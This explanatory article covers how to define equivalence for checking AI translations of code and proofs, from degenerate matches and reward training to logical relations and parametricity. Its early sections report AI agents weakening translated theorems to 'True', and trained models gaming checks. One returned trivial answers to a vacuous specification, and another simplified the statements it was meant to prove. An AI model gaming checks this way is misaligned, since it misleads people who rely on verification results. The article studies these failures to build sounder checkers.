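# Choosing a notion of equivalence for checking AI translations of code and mathematics

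## What a translation checker compares, and how a match can be empty

Translation between formal languages is routine in computing. Compilers turn source code into machine code, and programmers move old software into newer languages. People also translate theorems and customers' requirements from prose into formal language so that a computer can check them. AI systems built on large language models now do all of this quickly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert directing parallel AI agents moved CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof of its correctness, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are proof assistants, software in which people write definitions and proofs and a machine checks every step. The Lean version has almost 392,000 lines.

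A translation checker is a program that compares a translation (the target) with its original (the source) and accepts or rejects the translation. Writing one first requires defining when the source and target mean the same thing, and several natural-looking definitions accept pairs that have nothing in common.

### Four jobs, two of them with a formal source

The first case is translating code to code, such as C to Rust. C programs often have memory bugs that Rust's compiler rules out, so demand for this translation is steady. Source and target are both formal objects, but they are not directly comparable because the existing formal accounts of C and Rust describe behaviour in different terms. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) get around this by compiling both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language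 that C and Rust compilers share, and comparing them there.

Translating a development between proof assistants also starts from a formal source, and again both versions must be in one system before they can be formally compared. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (2026), a translation of a textbook's 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean, compiles the Lean text back into Rocq so that both versions are in Rocq. Wang and colleagues did not do this for CompCert. They have audits and tests, but no theorem relating the Rocq and Lean developments.

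A new proof of an old theorem can take any route, since the machine checks it, but the theorem's statement must keep its meaning in translation. Their first audit found 1,091 statements that the agents had reduced to `True`, the trivially true proposition. The builds had passed, partly because the top-level file imported none of the translated modules, so almost nothing was compiled. But a complete build would have passed too, because `True` is a valid proposition with a one-line proof. In another case, a theorem about floating-point numbers lost two assumptions in translation and became false. Agents found a counterexample while trying to prove it, and repaired the statement. Proof work tends to expose mistranslations that make a theorem false, but not those that make it easier to prove.

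When the source is prose, there is no formal original to compare the translation with. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of informal mathematics or requirements into a formal language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to a criterion of semantic equivalence, E, which a person has to choose. Because E concerns the meaning of ordinary language, the paper pairs it with a second criterion, V, an approximation of E that a system can compute. Much of the practical trouble comes from differences between E and V.

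For translations from prose to a formal statement, developers fill V in one of two ways. One is to have another AI read both texts. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system that builds Lean theories from the mathematical literature, has Lean check that a statement is well formed, then sends it to a separate AI reviewer with a checklist of recurring errors, such as using a library definition that differs subtly from the intended concept. The other way is to compare the candidate with a reference, a trusted formal version of the same statement. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use human-written references in *StepFun-Formalizer* because, they argue, strict judgement against the informal problem is hard to automate. The checker then compares two formal texts, but it will pass a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference.

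Translating prose into a program specification has the same gap at the source. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, such as that a sorting routine returns its input in ascending order. Unlike a theorem, it is a condition that some programs meet and others fail. References are no more reliable here. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications in one benchmark.

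### Propositions, proofs and two kinds of equality

Rocq and Lean both rest on type theory, in which every object has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles natural numbers has the type "natural number to natural number". Propositions are also types, and the objects of a proposition's type are its proofs, so proving P means constructing an object of type P. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q.

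People and AI systems rarely write these objects by hand. They write a script of commands, and the proof assistant uses it to build a proof term, the complete proof object. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks that the term has the required type, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the script. But the kernel compares the proof only with the formal statement being proved. It cannot check whether that statement matches anything outside the proof assistant.

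Type theory has two notions of equality, and they mark the two ends of the range in which a checker has to work. Two expressions are definitionally equal when computing and unfolding definitions turns them into the same expression. The kernel tests this by itself, with no proof from the user. Lean defines addition on natural numbers by two rules that look at the second number:

- n + 0 is n
- n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1

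The rule for zero makes n + 0 and n definitionally equal. This doesn't hold for 0 + n and n, because the second number is now the variable n, so neither rule applies and the computation is stuck. The equation 0 + n = n is still true for every n, and it has a short proof by induction. The two sides are therefore provably equal, which means that the proposition "0 + n = n" has a proof term, even though computation alone does not find it. Every definitional equality is also provable, but some provable equalities, such as this one, are not definitional.

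Definitional equality is far too strict a test of translation. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that it treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same statement, but x + y = z and y + x = z as different ones. Mathematicians would consider the last two the same claim, but getting from one to the other requires the theorem that addition commutes, and definitional equality covers only what follows by computation. The test is even stricter across files. According to Theorem Labs, the same source code for a data type, written in two files, produces two types that are not definitionally equal.

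The obvious repair is to accept a pair of statements P and Q whenever somebody can prove that each implies the other. This works well for x + y = z and y + x = z. Neither equation holds for all values of x, y and z, so a proof that one implies the other has to use its premise. But if P and Q are both proved theorems, the premise isn't needed. Given a proof p of P and a proof q of Q, the function that takes any proof of P, ignores it and returns q is a valid proof that P implies Q. The function that takes any proof of Q and returns p proves the converse. This works whatever P and Q are about, so "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" count as equivalent.

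Requiring provable equality of the two propositions does not help in Lean, because one of its standard axioms, propositional extensionality, makes propositions that imply each other equal. Better provers make the problem worse, since they can prove more statements outright. When Li and colleagues let a language model use any proof that compiles, it proved both directions for 43 or 45 of 104 pairs that state different things, depending on the prompt.

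### Four empty matches

A match is degenerate, or empty, when a pair satisfies the definition of equivalence for reasons unrelated to the content of either side. The case of two theorems is the best known of four:

- Both statements are provable, so each implication can ignore its premise.
- Both specifications are unsatisfiable, so they agree on every program by rejecting every program, which happened in two of the equivalence proofs that Sosso and colleagues examined.
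- The relation between the source's data type and the target's links every value on one side to every value on the other, so that any function whatever sends related inputs to related outputs.
- The target's assumptions contradict each other, as when a translator keeps the axioms of the real numbers but defines the set of reals to be empty, and from a contradiction every equivalence follows.

None of these needs a faulty proof. The kernel would accept all four, and correctly.

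### What a definition has to do

A definition of equivalence must at least exclude degenerate matches, but it could do that by rejecting nearly everything. To be useful, it must also hold when translations are used inside larger programs, allow redesign, be provable with reasonable effort, and stay sound when a translator is optimised against it.

Survival inside larger programs means that if a checker accepts a translated part, the whole program should still match once that part is in place. Wang and colleagues built a small example of a definition that fails this requirement. CompCert's proofs relate a program's memory before and after a compiler pass, and the agents tried a deliberately weakened relation that required only that corresponding cells hold the same value. If two source cells both correspond to one target cell and all three hold 0, the relation holds. The source program then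 writes 1 into one of its cells, and the target program correctly writes 1 into the shared cell. The other source cell still holds 0 while its target cell holds 1, so the relation no longer holds. CompCert's real relation forbids such overlaps.

A subtler case from the same port concerned membership in a list. Rocq's library defines it by two rules: an element is in a list if it matches the head, or if it is in the tail. An agent translated this as "some member of the list matches the element". The Rocq library itself proves that the two are logically equivalent, but later proofs reason by going through the two rules, which the translation no longer had. A review caught the change and the agents restored the original form. Whether this counts as a mistranslation depends on the purpose, since the change would be acceptable to someone who wants only the final theorem but not to someone who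 wants to keep building on the translated library.

That example conflicts with the equally real need for redesign. A good Rust programmer replaces a C array of variable length with a `Vec`, which holds a pointer to memory elsewhere, so a checker that required the same layout would reject good Rust. Sometimes the target language forces the change. CompCert describes a program that runs forever by an infinite list of events. The version of Lean used in the port cannot define infinite data that way, so the agents represented the list as a function from positions to events. This changed when two lists count as equal. In Lean, two such functions are equal if they agree at every position, whereas Rocq does not automatically treat two infinite lists with the same entries as equal. The agents had to check every place that relied on the difference.

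Redesigning a data representation is also more useful when proofs can carry over to the new one. *The Marriage of Univalence and Parametricity* (2019) gives an example in which a proof that addition commutes transfers automatically from one representation of the natural numbers to a binary one. But a redesign can also lose information that programs can observe. Floating-point arithmetic has special "not a number" values whose sign and spare bits a C program can read back from memory. Lean's own model of floating-point numbers merges these values into one, so a translation that used it would get all the ordinary arithmetic right but lose the sign and spare bits.

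Whether anybody uses a definition of equivalence depends on how much money and work it takes to check. Kim and colleagues report an average of 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per C-to-Rust translation, which is cheap compared with an expert's time, although their 519 test programs were small. Theorem Labs needed about 215,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of source. The CompCert port did without an equivalence proof but still took substantial work, with review and repair of definitions accounting for about 59 per cent of all the text that the AI models are on record as having processed. The old and new compilers produced identical intermediate code for every one of more than 18,000 programs that could be compared. Even so, Wang and colleagues concede that the tests would not have caught a wrong rule in the Lean account of C that left too many programs without defined behaviour.

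### When the verdict is also a reward

Developers increasingly train translators by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A checker often provides the score. Wu and colleagues reward their translator when BEq, a restricted search for a proof in each direction, matches its output to the reference. *ReForm* (2025) gives a reward of 1 when Lean accepts the statement and an AI judge finds it consistent with the prose, and 0 otherwise. Training of this kind also rewards any wrong translation that the checker accepts.

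Tan's thesis (2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives an example of this. Tan trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A program that met its specification scored 1, one that only compiled scored 0.1, and an attempt to alter the specification scored 0. The average score on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read some of the output, including two programs that the verifier had correctly accepted. In one, a problem about packing cowbells, the specification required only a result of at least zero, and the model returned 0. In the other, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

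Tan read the output for only five problems, so readers can't tell from the thesis how much of the gain came from empty matches. Training on problems screened for faithful specifications peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. Some of that drop must come from the screening, which also removed the easiest problems.

A rare loophole does not stay rare under this kind of training because of how attempts are scored. Tan's first runs drew eight attempts at each problem and scored each one relative to the group. Suppose seven honest attempts fail and score 0, while one exploits a degenerate match and scores 1. The group average is 1/8, so the exploit scores 7/8 above it and the update makes the exploit more likely. A checker that wrongly accepts one translation in a thousand may be fine for sorting the output of a model that never trained on its verdicts, but that error rate is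 a poor guide to how often it will wrongly accept translations from a model that has trained on them for hundreds of steps.

Other teams have patched this problem. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives zero reward to vacuous ones such as `ensures true`, which any program satisfies, or `requires false`, which excludes every input, because an empty specification that passes can outscore a serious attempt that fails. *GAR* (2025) trained a model to prove theorems and found that, without a penalty for changing the statement, the model simplified what it was supposed to prove. By the fourth training step, it had modified 74 per cent of statements at least once. With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40 per cent. Patches like these work against tricks that somebody has already thought of. A definition that excludes degenerate matches outright would not require the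 designer to predict them.

Li and colleagues note that an evaluator that rejects valid rewordings also hinders the translator's training. A model that gets no credit for y + x = z when the reference has x + y = z learns the reference author's habits along with the mathematics.

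## Programs: the same behaviour in every context, proved type by type

A translated function is safe to use if the program around it still gives the same results. Contextual equivalence uses this condition as its definition. A context, written C[ ], is a program with one hole, and C[e] is that program with the fragment e in the hole. Two fragments e₁ and e₂ are contextually equivalent if C[e₁] and C[e₂] give the same result for every context C. Equivalent fragments remain equivalent inside any larger program because the definition covers every context.

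### Every context, one observable result

Skorstengaard (2019), in *An Introduction to Logical Relations*, states the definition for a small typed language. For two fragments e₁ and e₂ of the same type:

e₁ ≈ e₂ if and only if, for every closing context C that returns a Boolean and every value v, C[e₁] evaluates to v exactly when C[e₂] evaluates to v.

A closing context supplies a value for every variable the fragment leaves open, so the completed program can run. The restriction to Booleans avoids circularity, because if completed programs could return functions, comparing their results would require already knowing when two functions are equivalent.

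The idea goes back to Morris's *Lambda-Calculus Models of Programming Languages* (1968). The lambda calculus is a minimal language in which running a program means simplifying an expression until it reaches a final form, where no further step applies. Some expressions simplify forever. Morris says that A extends B if, in every context where B leads to a final form, A leads to the same one. A and B are "extensionally equivalent" if each extends the other. Extension alone is close to what later authors call refinement. *Equivalence in functional languages with effects* credits Plotkin with adapting this in 1975 to languages that evaluate a function's argument before the call. Plotkin (1977) then gave a version for PCF, a small typed language with arithmetic and recursion, in which a program is a complete expression that returns a number or a truth value. Two fragments match if, in every program,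 either both versions are undefined or both return the same constant.

Morris also showed that an equivalence on the pure lambda calculus accepts only extensionally equivalent pairs if it has four properties: it separates at least one pair, it accepts expressions that simplify to each other, it still holds when both expressions are placed in the same context, and it never matches an expression that has a final form with one that has none. A more lenient definition for that language must therefore give up at least one of these properties.

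### What counts as a result

The definition leaves open which contexts to allow and which observations to make, as *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) notes. *Observational Equivalence and Full Abstraction in the Symmetric Interaction Combinators* (2009) gives a general form that makes the choice of observations explicit. For any set S of programs, such as those that terminate, a and b are S-equivalent if, for every context C, C[a] is in S exactly when C[b] is.

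If S contains every program, or none, every pair of programs passes. A proof of equivalence can then be correct without showing that the two programs behave alike.

Many definitions of equivalence observe only whether a program stops. This is enough in a language with infinite loops, where a context can turn any difference between values into a difference in termination, for instance by looping forever if the result is 7 and stopping otherwise. *Operational Semantics and Program Equivalence* (Pitts, 2002) points out that in ML, the family of functional languages that includes OCaml, observing termination gives the same equivalence as inspecting the printed results. But in a language where every program terminates, a definition that observes only termination can accidentally make all programs of the same type equivalent. *Modeling Reachability Types with Logical Relations* (2023) deals with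 a language of this kind and compares Boolean answers instead. *Program Equivalence for Algebraic Effects via Modalities* (2019) includes an explicit condition, called consistency, that the equivalence must distinguish at least two computations. The problem matters for translations between Rocq and Lean because both systems require most functions to terminate.

A translation may change anything the observation leaves out. Suppose one password check stops at the first wrong character and another always goes through the whole string. They return the same answers, so they are contextually equivalent in a language without a clock, but an attacker who can time the first one learns how many leading characters were right. Similarly, a program may overwrite a secret key in memory after using it, as a precaution. Deleting the overwrite changes no result, and compilers do delete such code. A translation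 can also need a hundred times as much memory as the original and still count as equivalent.

Anyone who cares about these things has to add them to the definition. *A robust graph-based approach to observational equivalence* (2019) does this for running time by counting execution steps. Its definition has a parameter Q, a relation that the two programs' step counts must satisfy. If Q is equality, the programs match only if they take the same number of steps. If Q relates every number to every other, the step counts don't matter and the definition considers only termination.

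Ruling out information leaks requires a different kind of condition, one that compares two runs of the same program. As Skorstengaard describes it, two runs with the same public input but different secret inputs must produce the same public results. A program that sets a public variable to 0 when a secret number is positive, and to 1 otherwise, fails this condition because it reveals whether the number is positive. An equivalent translation leaks the same information through its results as the source does, but it may leak more through its timing.

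### Testing a sum

A small example in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic shows how far testing gets. Such numbers run from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and any larger result wraps around, which means that the machine keeps only the remainder after division by 2³². Suppose the source adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, counting down:

```
s = 0
while n > 0:
    s = s + n
    n = n - 1
return s
```

The translator replaces the loop with the schoolbook formula:

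```
return n * (n + 1) / 2
```

The loop and the formula agree for every n up to 65,535, and at 65,535 both return 2,147,450,880. At n = 65,536, the loop returns the correct sum, 2,147,516,416, which still fits into 32 bits. The formula first computes 65,536 × 65,537 = 4,295,032,832, which is too large for 32 bits. The product wraps around to 65,536, and the formula returns half of that, 32,768.

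Each test is one context, such as a program that calls the function with 100 and checks for 5,050, so a test suite is a finite sample of the contexts in the definition. Here the choice of sample matters more than its size. A suite of 65,536 tests that covers every n from 0 to 65,535 passes. Twenty inputs drawn at random from the whole 32-bit range would almost certainly expose the error, because the formula is wrong on exactly half of them. (Over all inputs the loop returns each 32-bit number exactly once, and the formula always loses the top bit of the answer.)

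Now suppose the translator repairs the formula by halving whichever of n and n + 1 is even before multiplying. This version is right on every input except n = 4,294,967,295, where n + 1 wraps around to 0, so the formula returns 0 while the loop returns 2,147,483,648. Each random test has a one in 4.3 billion chance of finding this error, although a tester who routinely tries the largest value would find it at once. If the source had instead counted i up from 1 while i ≤ n, the loop would never have stopped on this input, because no 32-bit number exceeds n.

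A third version is correct for all inputs, as proved below. It returns (n/2) × (n + 1) for even n and n × (n/2 + 1) for odd n, where n/2 rounds down.

A function with a single 32-bit argument can be tested on all 4.3 billion inputs. Two such arguments make about 18 quintillion combinations, and a function that takes another function as its argument has no practical list of inputs. Even trying every argument once may not be enough. Pitts gives two OCaml functions, f and g, which each take a memory cell and return a memory cell. The function f has two private cells, a and b, and returns b if the caller passes in a, and a otherwise. The function g has two private cells, c and d, and returns d if the caller passes in d, and c otherwise.

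A caller without access to the private cells gets an unfamiliar cell containing 0 from either function. The difference shows only when the caller passes that result back in. For any new cell z, f(z) is a and f(f(z)) is b, whereas g(z) and g(g(z)) are both c. A context can therefore distinguish the functions by checking whether the first and second results are the same cell, which is true for g but not for f.

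### Why a direct proof gets stuck

Although one context in which two fragments behave differently is enough to prove that they are not equivalent, a proof of equivalence has to cover every context. The obvious method is induction. Contexts are built from smaller contexts, so one can try to prove the claim for the parts and then for the whole.

Induction over the parts of a program fails at functions. Skorstengaard shows this on a simpler problem, proving that every program in a small typed language terminates. The difficult case is a function call, e₁ e₂. By induction, e₁ evaluates to some function and e₂ to some value, but the induction hypothesis does not show that the function's body terminates when run with that value. Pitts describes the same problem for contextual equivalence. To run "let x = e₁ in e₂", the machine runs e₂ with the value of e₁ in place of x. This new expression is not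 a part of the original, so the induction hypothesis does not apply to it.

The solution is to prove a stronger property, which for functions should include how they behave when called, because the induction relies on that. Tait used this idea in a 1967 termination proof, and the name "logical relations" comes from a 1973 memorandum by Plotkin.

### A relation for each type

Take a language with 32-bit numbers, pairs, functions, conditionals and a loop that repeats a step a given number of times. It has no memory cells and no unbounded recursion, so every program terminates. The logical relation says, for each type, when two values of that type are related:

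- **Numbers.** Two numbers are related if they are the same number.
- **Pairs.** ⟨a₁, b₁⟩ and ⟨a₂, b₂⟩ are related at type A × B if a₁ and a₂ are related at A, and b₁ and b₂ are related at B.
- **Functions.** f₁ and f₂ are related at type A → B if, for all a₁ and a₂ related at A, the calls f₁ a₁ and f₂ a₂ are related at B.

Two expressions, such as the calls in the last clause, are related if they evaluate to related values. Expressions with free variables are related if replacing each variable with related values in the two expressions always gives related expressions. The definition is not circular, because the clause for each type uses only the smaller types that make up that type.

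The function clause allows the two arguments to differ, as long as they are related. This matters because a context can build an argument from the fragment in its hole, so replacing e₁ with e₂ changes the argument too.

The first thing to prove about any such relation is the fundamental theorem, that every well-typed expression is related to itself. For a number this is trivial. For an expression with free variables it means that replacing the variables with different but related values gives related results, which constrains the whole language. The proof has one lemma for each way of forming an expression. By the lemma for calls, if e₁ and e₂ are related at A → B, and d₁ and d₂ are related at A, then e₁ d₁ and e₂ d₂ are related at B. The direct induction got stuck on this case, but now it follows from the function clause, since e₁ and e₂ evaluate to related functions and d₁ and d₂ to related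 arguments.

*Cambria* (2026), which applies the method to a language with user-defined side effects, reaches contextual equivalence by the same three steps. The first is the fundamental theorem. The second is a "plugging lemma": if e₁ and e₂ are related, then C[e₁] and C[e₂] are related for every context C. The proof works outwards from the hole. At each layer, the part that contains the hole is related by induction, and the fundamental theorem relates every other part to itself. The third step is adequacy, which Skorstengaard calls soundness. When C completes the program, C[e₁] and C[e₂] return a number or a Boolean. Related values of those types are equal, so both programs return the same result, and e₁ and e₂ are contextually equivalent.

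Adequacy also rules out a relation that is too permissive. If the first clause related every number to every other, the fundamental theorem would still hold and be easier to prove. But a program that returns 1 would be related to a program that returns 2, so the last step would fail. The relation therefore has to be equality wherever a user can see the result. Data hidden inside a module can be related more freely, and proofs about changes of representation use this freedom.

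### Two equivalences in full

The summing loop and the third version of the formula are both functions from numbers to numbers. To show that they are related under the function clause, we only need to prove that they return the same number for every n.

Let T be the exact value of n(n + 1)/2, without wrapping. The loop adds the numbers from n down to 1. Wrapping after each addition leaves the same remainder as wrapping once at the end, so the loop returns the remainder of T on division by 2³². If n is even, n/2 is exact and n + 1 is at most 2³² − 1, so neither wraps. Their exact product is T, so after wrapping the formula returns the remainder of T. If n is odd, n/2 rounds down to (n − 1)/2, and adding 1 gives (n + 1)/2, which is at most 2³¹ and so does not wrap. Its exact product with n is also T, so the formula returns the same remainder. The two functions therefore agree for every n, which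 means they are related, and by adequacy no program in the language returns a different result when one replaces the other.

The second example uses all three clauses. Each of these functions takes a pair p, which consists of a function and a number:

- twice₁ applies the function to the number, does so again, and adds the two results.
- twice₂ applies the function to the number once and multiplies the result by 2.

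To show that twice₁ and twice₂ are related, take any two related pairs, ⟨f₁, n₁⟩ and ⟨f₂, n₂⟩. By the pair clause, f₁ and f₂ are related, and so are n₁ and n₂. By the number clause, n₁ and n₂ are the same number, n. By the function clause, f₁ n and f₂ n evaluate to related results, and since these are numbers, they are the same number, m. The language has no memory, so calling f₁ on n a second time gives m again. So twice₁ returns m + m and twice₂ returns 2 × m, and these are equal in 32-bit arithmetic too, because both are the remainder of 2m. The proof works for every function that a program in the language could pass in, including functions built from twice₁ or twice₂.

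### Unbounded recursion and mutable memory

Real languages have types that refer to themselves. A tree, for example, is either a leaf or a node that contains a number and two more trees. A type may even contain functions that take arguments of that same type. The clause defining the relation for such a type would have to use that same relation, so the definition would be circular. Such types also allow programs that run forever.

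Step-indexing solves the problem by counting computation steps. *Logical Step-Indexed Logical Relations* (Dreyer, Ahmed and Birkedal, 2011) credits the technique to Appel and McAllester. For each number k, two values are related if no use of them that takes fewer than k steps can reveal a difference. The clause for a self-referring type at k steps uses the relation only at fewer than k steps, so the definition eventually reaches zero steps, where all values are trivially related. The full relation requires two values to be related for every k. Two functions that first differ on the thousandth pass through a loop are related for small k but not for large k, so the full relation does not hold between them.

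When comparing two programs, one usually counts the steps of only one of them. Expressions e₁ and e₂ are related for k steps if, whenever e₁ finishes in j < k steps, e₂ also finishes, in any number of steps, and the two results are related for the remaining k − j steps. A fast program can therefore be related to a slow one. This definition covers only one direction, because e₁ and e₂ are also related if e₁ runs forever and e₂ stops. A second proof with the roles exchanged establishes equivalence. Proofs about recursive functions use induction on the number of steps. To prove that two functions are related for k steps, one may assume that they are related for fewer, because the recursive call uses up a step.

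Mutable memory allows recursion even in a language whose types never refer to themselves. In Skorstengaard's example, a memory cell contains a function that reads the cell and calls the function stored there. The function therefore calls itself, and the program never ends.

Memory also makes it harder to say when two functions are related, because their behaviour depends on what the cells contain when the functions are called. The standard answer is a "world", a record of what each cell may contain. The function clause then has to hold in every later world, since the program may create more cells before it calls the function. Skorstengaard uses worlds to prove that single programs never get stuck. For two programs, a world also records how one program's cells correspond to the other's.

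Another pair of functions from Pitts shows what such a record is for. Both return a running total of the numbers that callers pass in. One adds each number to a private cell a and returns the contents of a. The other subtracts each number from a private cell b and returns the negative of b. The world for this pair would record that b always contains the negative of a. This is true at the start, when both cells contain 0, and every call keeps it true, so the two functions always return the same total. The CompCert port's weakened memory relation was also true at first, but a correct write could make it false.

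Cells can contain functions, and whether a function is acceptable depends on the world, so a world is a table of conditions that refer to worlds. Skorstengaard notes that no set of worlds fits this description exactly. Step-indexing gives an approximate solution, in which two conditions need to agree only for the number of steps that remain.

This counting makes proofs long. Dreyer and colleagues call the arithmetic "tedious, error-prone, and proof-obscuring", and they designed a logic that hides it behind an operator called "later". A statement marked "later" has to hold only after one more step, so a proof can use the induction without mentioning k.

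### Relating two languages

Contextual equivalence compares two program fragments by placing each in the same surrounding program, so it can't directly compare a Rocq function with a Lean function. Kim and colleagues solved this problem for C and Rust by compiling both programs into one intermediate language. A logical relation is another option, because its clauses don't require the two sides to be in the same language.

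Suppose the source is a functional language and the target is machine code. The clause for numbers can relate the number 5 to a machine word that contains 5. The clause for pairs can relate a pair to the address of two neighbouring words whose contents are related to the pair's components. A source function is related to a piece of code if, whenever the code starts with a representation of an argument, it finishes with a representation of the function's result on that argument.

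Benton and Hur (2009), in *Biorthogonality, Step-Indexing and Compiler Correctness*, defined such a relation between a typed functional language with recursion and the code of a simple abstract machine. Hur and Dreyer (2011), in *A Kripke Logical Relation Between ML and Assembly*, defined one for an ML-like language with mutable memory. Both relations depend only on how the target code behaves, so the code could be written by a person or an AI system instead of a compiler. If each target component is related to its source component, then the linked target program is related to the linked source program and, by adequacy, the two programs have the same observable result.

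The relations between types need as much scrutiny as the proofs. If the relation for an argument type links no source value to any target value, the function clause holds trivially, so it relates every source function to every target function.

*Linking Types for Multi-Language Software* (2017) describes a different approach, taken by Perconti and Ahmed. They embed the source and target languages in one larger language, so a single program can contain parts written in either. A fragment and its translation can then fill the same hole in a program, and ordinary contextual equivalence applies to them. The contexts include arbitrary target code, which may have come from a third language.

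### Linking with code that the source could not express

An equivalence proof covers only the contexts included in its definition of equivalence. Adding a feature to a language adds contexts, which can distinguish fragments that used to be equivalent. The proof that twice₁ and twice₂ are equivalent is correct for the original language, where a function always gives the same answer when called twice. Suppose a program links them with code from a language that has mutable memory, and passes in a function that returns 1 on its first call and 2 on its second. Then twice₁ returns 1 + 2 = 3, and twice₂ returns 2 × 1 = 2.

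The two running totals have the same weakness. They match because ML code cannot read the private cells. After compilation, C code in the same program can read that memory. After one call with 5, it would read 5 in one version and −5 in the other.

Plotkin found a purer case in PCF. Two functions, M₀ and M₁, each take a function a of two truth values and make three checks:

- a returns true if its first argument is true and its second never finishes.
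- a returns true if its second argument is true and its first never finishes.
- a returns false if both arguments are false.

If all three checks succeed, M₀ returns 0 and M₁ returns 1. Otherwise both run forever. No PCF function passes all three, because PCF evaluates one thing at a time, and a function that starts with the argument that never finishes will never return. M₀ and M₁ are therefore equivalent in PCF. An "or" that evaluates both its arguments in parallel does pass all three checks, so if it is added to the language, M₀ and M₁ are no longer equivalent.

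Correctness theorems for compilers have the same limit. CompCert's original theorem is about whole programs, and *Pyrosome* (2025) points out that a theorem of this form does not cover the usual practice of linking code from several sources. *Compiling With Classical Connectives* (2019) explains that a compiler may use only a simple part of the target language, and that its output may depend on conventions that all of its output follows but code from elsewhere can break.

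Theorems of compositional correctness are stronger and allow more linking, but they still leave gaps. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) constructs a compiler that satisfies whole-program, separate and compositional correctness but fails to preserve safety properties against arbitrary target code. Functions in its source language take a number or a Boolean, while functions in its target language take only numbers. Target code can therefore call a compiled Boolean function with a number that stands for neither "true" nor "false", which no source program can do.

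The right equivalence for a translation checker depends on which code will run alongside the translation. If a team translates a whole program and runs it alone, equivalence over source contexts may be enough. If the team replaces one module at a time, as in a gradual move from C to Rust, the contexts should include the untranslated code. *Linking Types* proposes that programmers mark the places in the source where a component may interact with code that its own language cannot express, such as code with mutable memory. These marks would determine which equivalences a compiler or checker may rely on at each place. With such a mark on the argument of twice₁, replacing twice₁ with twice₂ would no longer count as a valid change.

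## Data: relating two representations of the same thing

Two versions of a program can store the same information in different forms. One might store a date as a day, month and year, and the other as the number of days since 1970. When a module hides such data from its users, the logical relation between the two forms isn't fixed in advance. Somebody has to choose it, and a bad choice could make the check accept a degenerate match.

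### Two professors of complex numbers

Reynolds's 1983 paper *Types, Abstraction and Parametric Polymorphism* opens with a fable, reprinted in Zeilberger's *A fable* (2013), about two professors, Descartes and Bessel, who teach complex numbers to separate groups of students. Descartes defines a complex number as a pair of reals, and two are equal if both components agree. Bessel defines one as a nonnegative distance and an angle, and two are equal if the distances agree and the angles differ by a multiple of 2π, or if both distances are zero. Each professor then explains how to convert real numbers to complex ones, what i is, and how to add, multiply, conjugate and find magnitudes. After the first class, the registrar's office swaps the two groups by mistake. Neither professor says anything false to the new students, because after the first day both speak only in terms of these operations.

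Reynolds concludes that "type structure is a syntactic discipline for enforcing levels of abstraction". *The Essence of Reynolds*, by Brookes, O'Hearn and Reddy, says this went against the usual view at the time that types only classify values and rule out errors.

The fable works because of a relation between the two kinds of pair. Descartes's (x, y) matches Bessel's (r, θ) when x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. For example, (0, 1) matches (1, π/2), and both represent i. To multiply, Descartes computes (x₁x₂ − y₁y₂, x₁y₂ + x₂y₁), while Bessel multiplies the distances and adds the angles. If the inputs match, so do the products, by the angle-addition formulas. Matching pairs also have the same magnitude, which Descartes computes as √(x² + y²) and Bessel reads off as r.

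Equality has to respect the relation too. In Bessel's representation, i⁴ is (1, 2π) and the real number 1 is (1, 0). If Bessel had compared pairs component by component, i⁴ = 1 would have been false in his classroom but true in Descartes's.

Proof assistants have a similar problem, since each library defines the standard number systems in its own way. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) describes a translator from the proof assistant HOL-Light to Rocq. A file maps some HOL-Light names to Rocq expressions, so that a theorem about HOL-Light's natural numbers becomes a theorem about Rocq's. The output for one large library was 91 gigabytes, which is too much for anyone to check by reading.

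### Polymorphic types as relations

Reynolds turned the fable into a theorem about polymorphic functions, which work at every type. The function that reverses a list is an example, because it works the same way on numbers and characters. Its type is ∀X. List X → List X, where ∀X means "for every type X".

Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, explains the theorem by reading each type as a relation. Numbers, pairs and functions keep the clauses they had before. Two lists are related if they have the same length and their corresponding elements are related. The new clause is for ∀:

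g and g′ are related at ∀X. F(X) if and only if, for all types A and A′ and every relation R between them, g at type A and g′ at type A′ are related by F(R).

Here F(R) is the relation for the type F(X), with R in place of X. The types A and A′ can be as different as numbers and characters, and R can be any relation between them.

Every closed expression (one without free variables) is related to itself at its own type. This result, called the abstraction theorem or parametricity, extends the fundamental theorem of logical relations to polymorphic types, and the proof is the same kind of induction. It depends on polymorphic functions in this language being able to pass values of type X around but not look inside them. Reynolds stated the theorem for a model in which types are ordinary sets, and later proved that no such model exists. Wadler notes that the theorem and its proof still hold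 in other models.

With the theorem, we can infer a lot about a function from its type alone. Let r be any function of type ∀X. List X → List X.

1. By the abstraction theorem, r is related to itself. So for all A, A′ and R, the versions of r at A and at A′ are related at List R → List R.
2. By the function clause, if xs and xs′ have the same length and their elements are related by R, then the same is true of r(xs) and r(xs′).
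3. Now let R be a function a from A to A′, so that x is related to x′ exactly when a(x) = x′. Then xs′ must be map a xs, the list that results from applying a to every element of xs.
4. Step 2 becomes map a (r xs) = r (map a xs).

Wadler calls such results free theorems because we can get them without reading the function's code. For example, reversing the list a, b, c and then converting the letters to character codes gives [99, 98, 97], and so does converting first and then reversing. A function that deletes odd numbers does not satisfy the equation. Applying it to [1, 2, 3] and then adding 1 gives [3], but adding 1 first gives [2, 3, 4], and deleting the odd numbers then leaves [2, 4]. This function has to test the numbers, so its type is only List Int → List Int, and the theorem does not apply.

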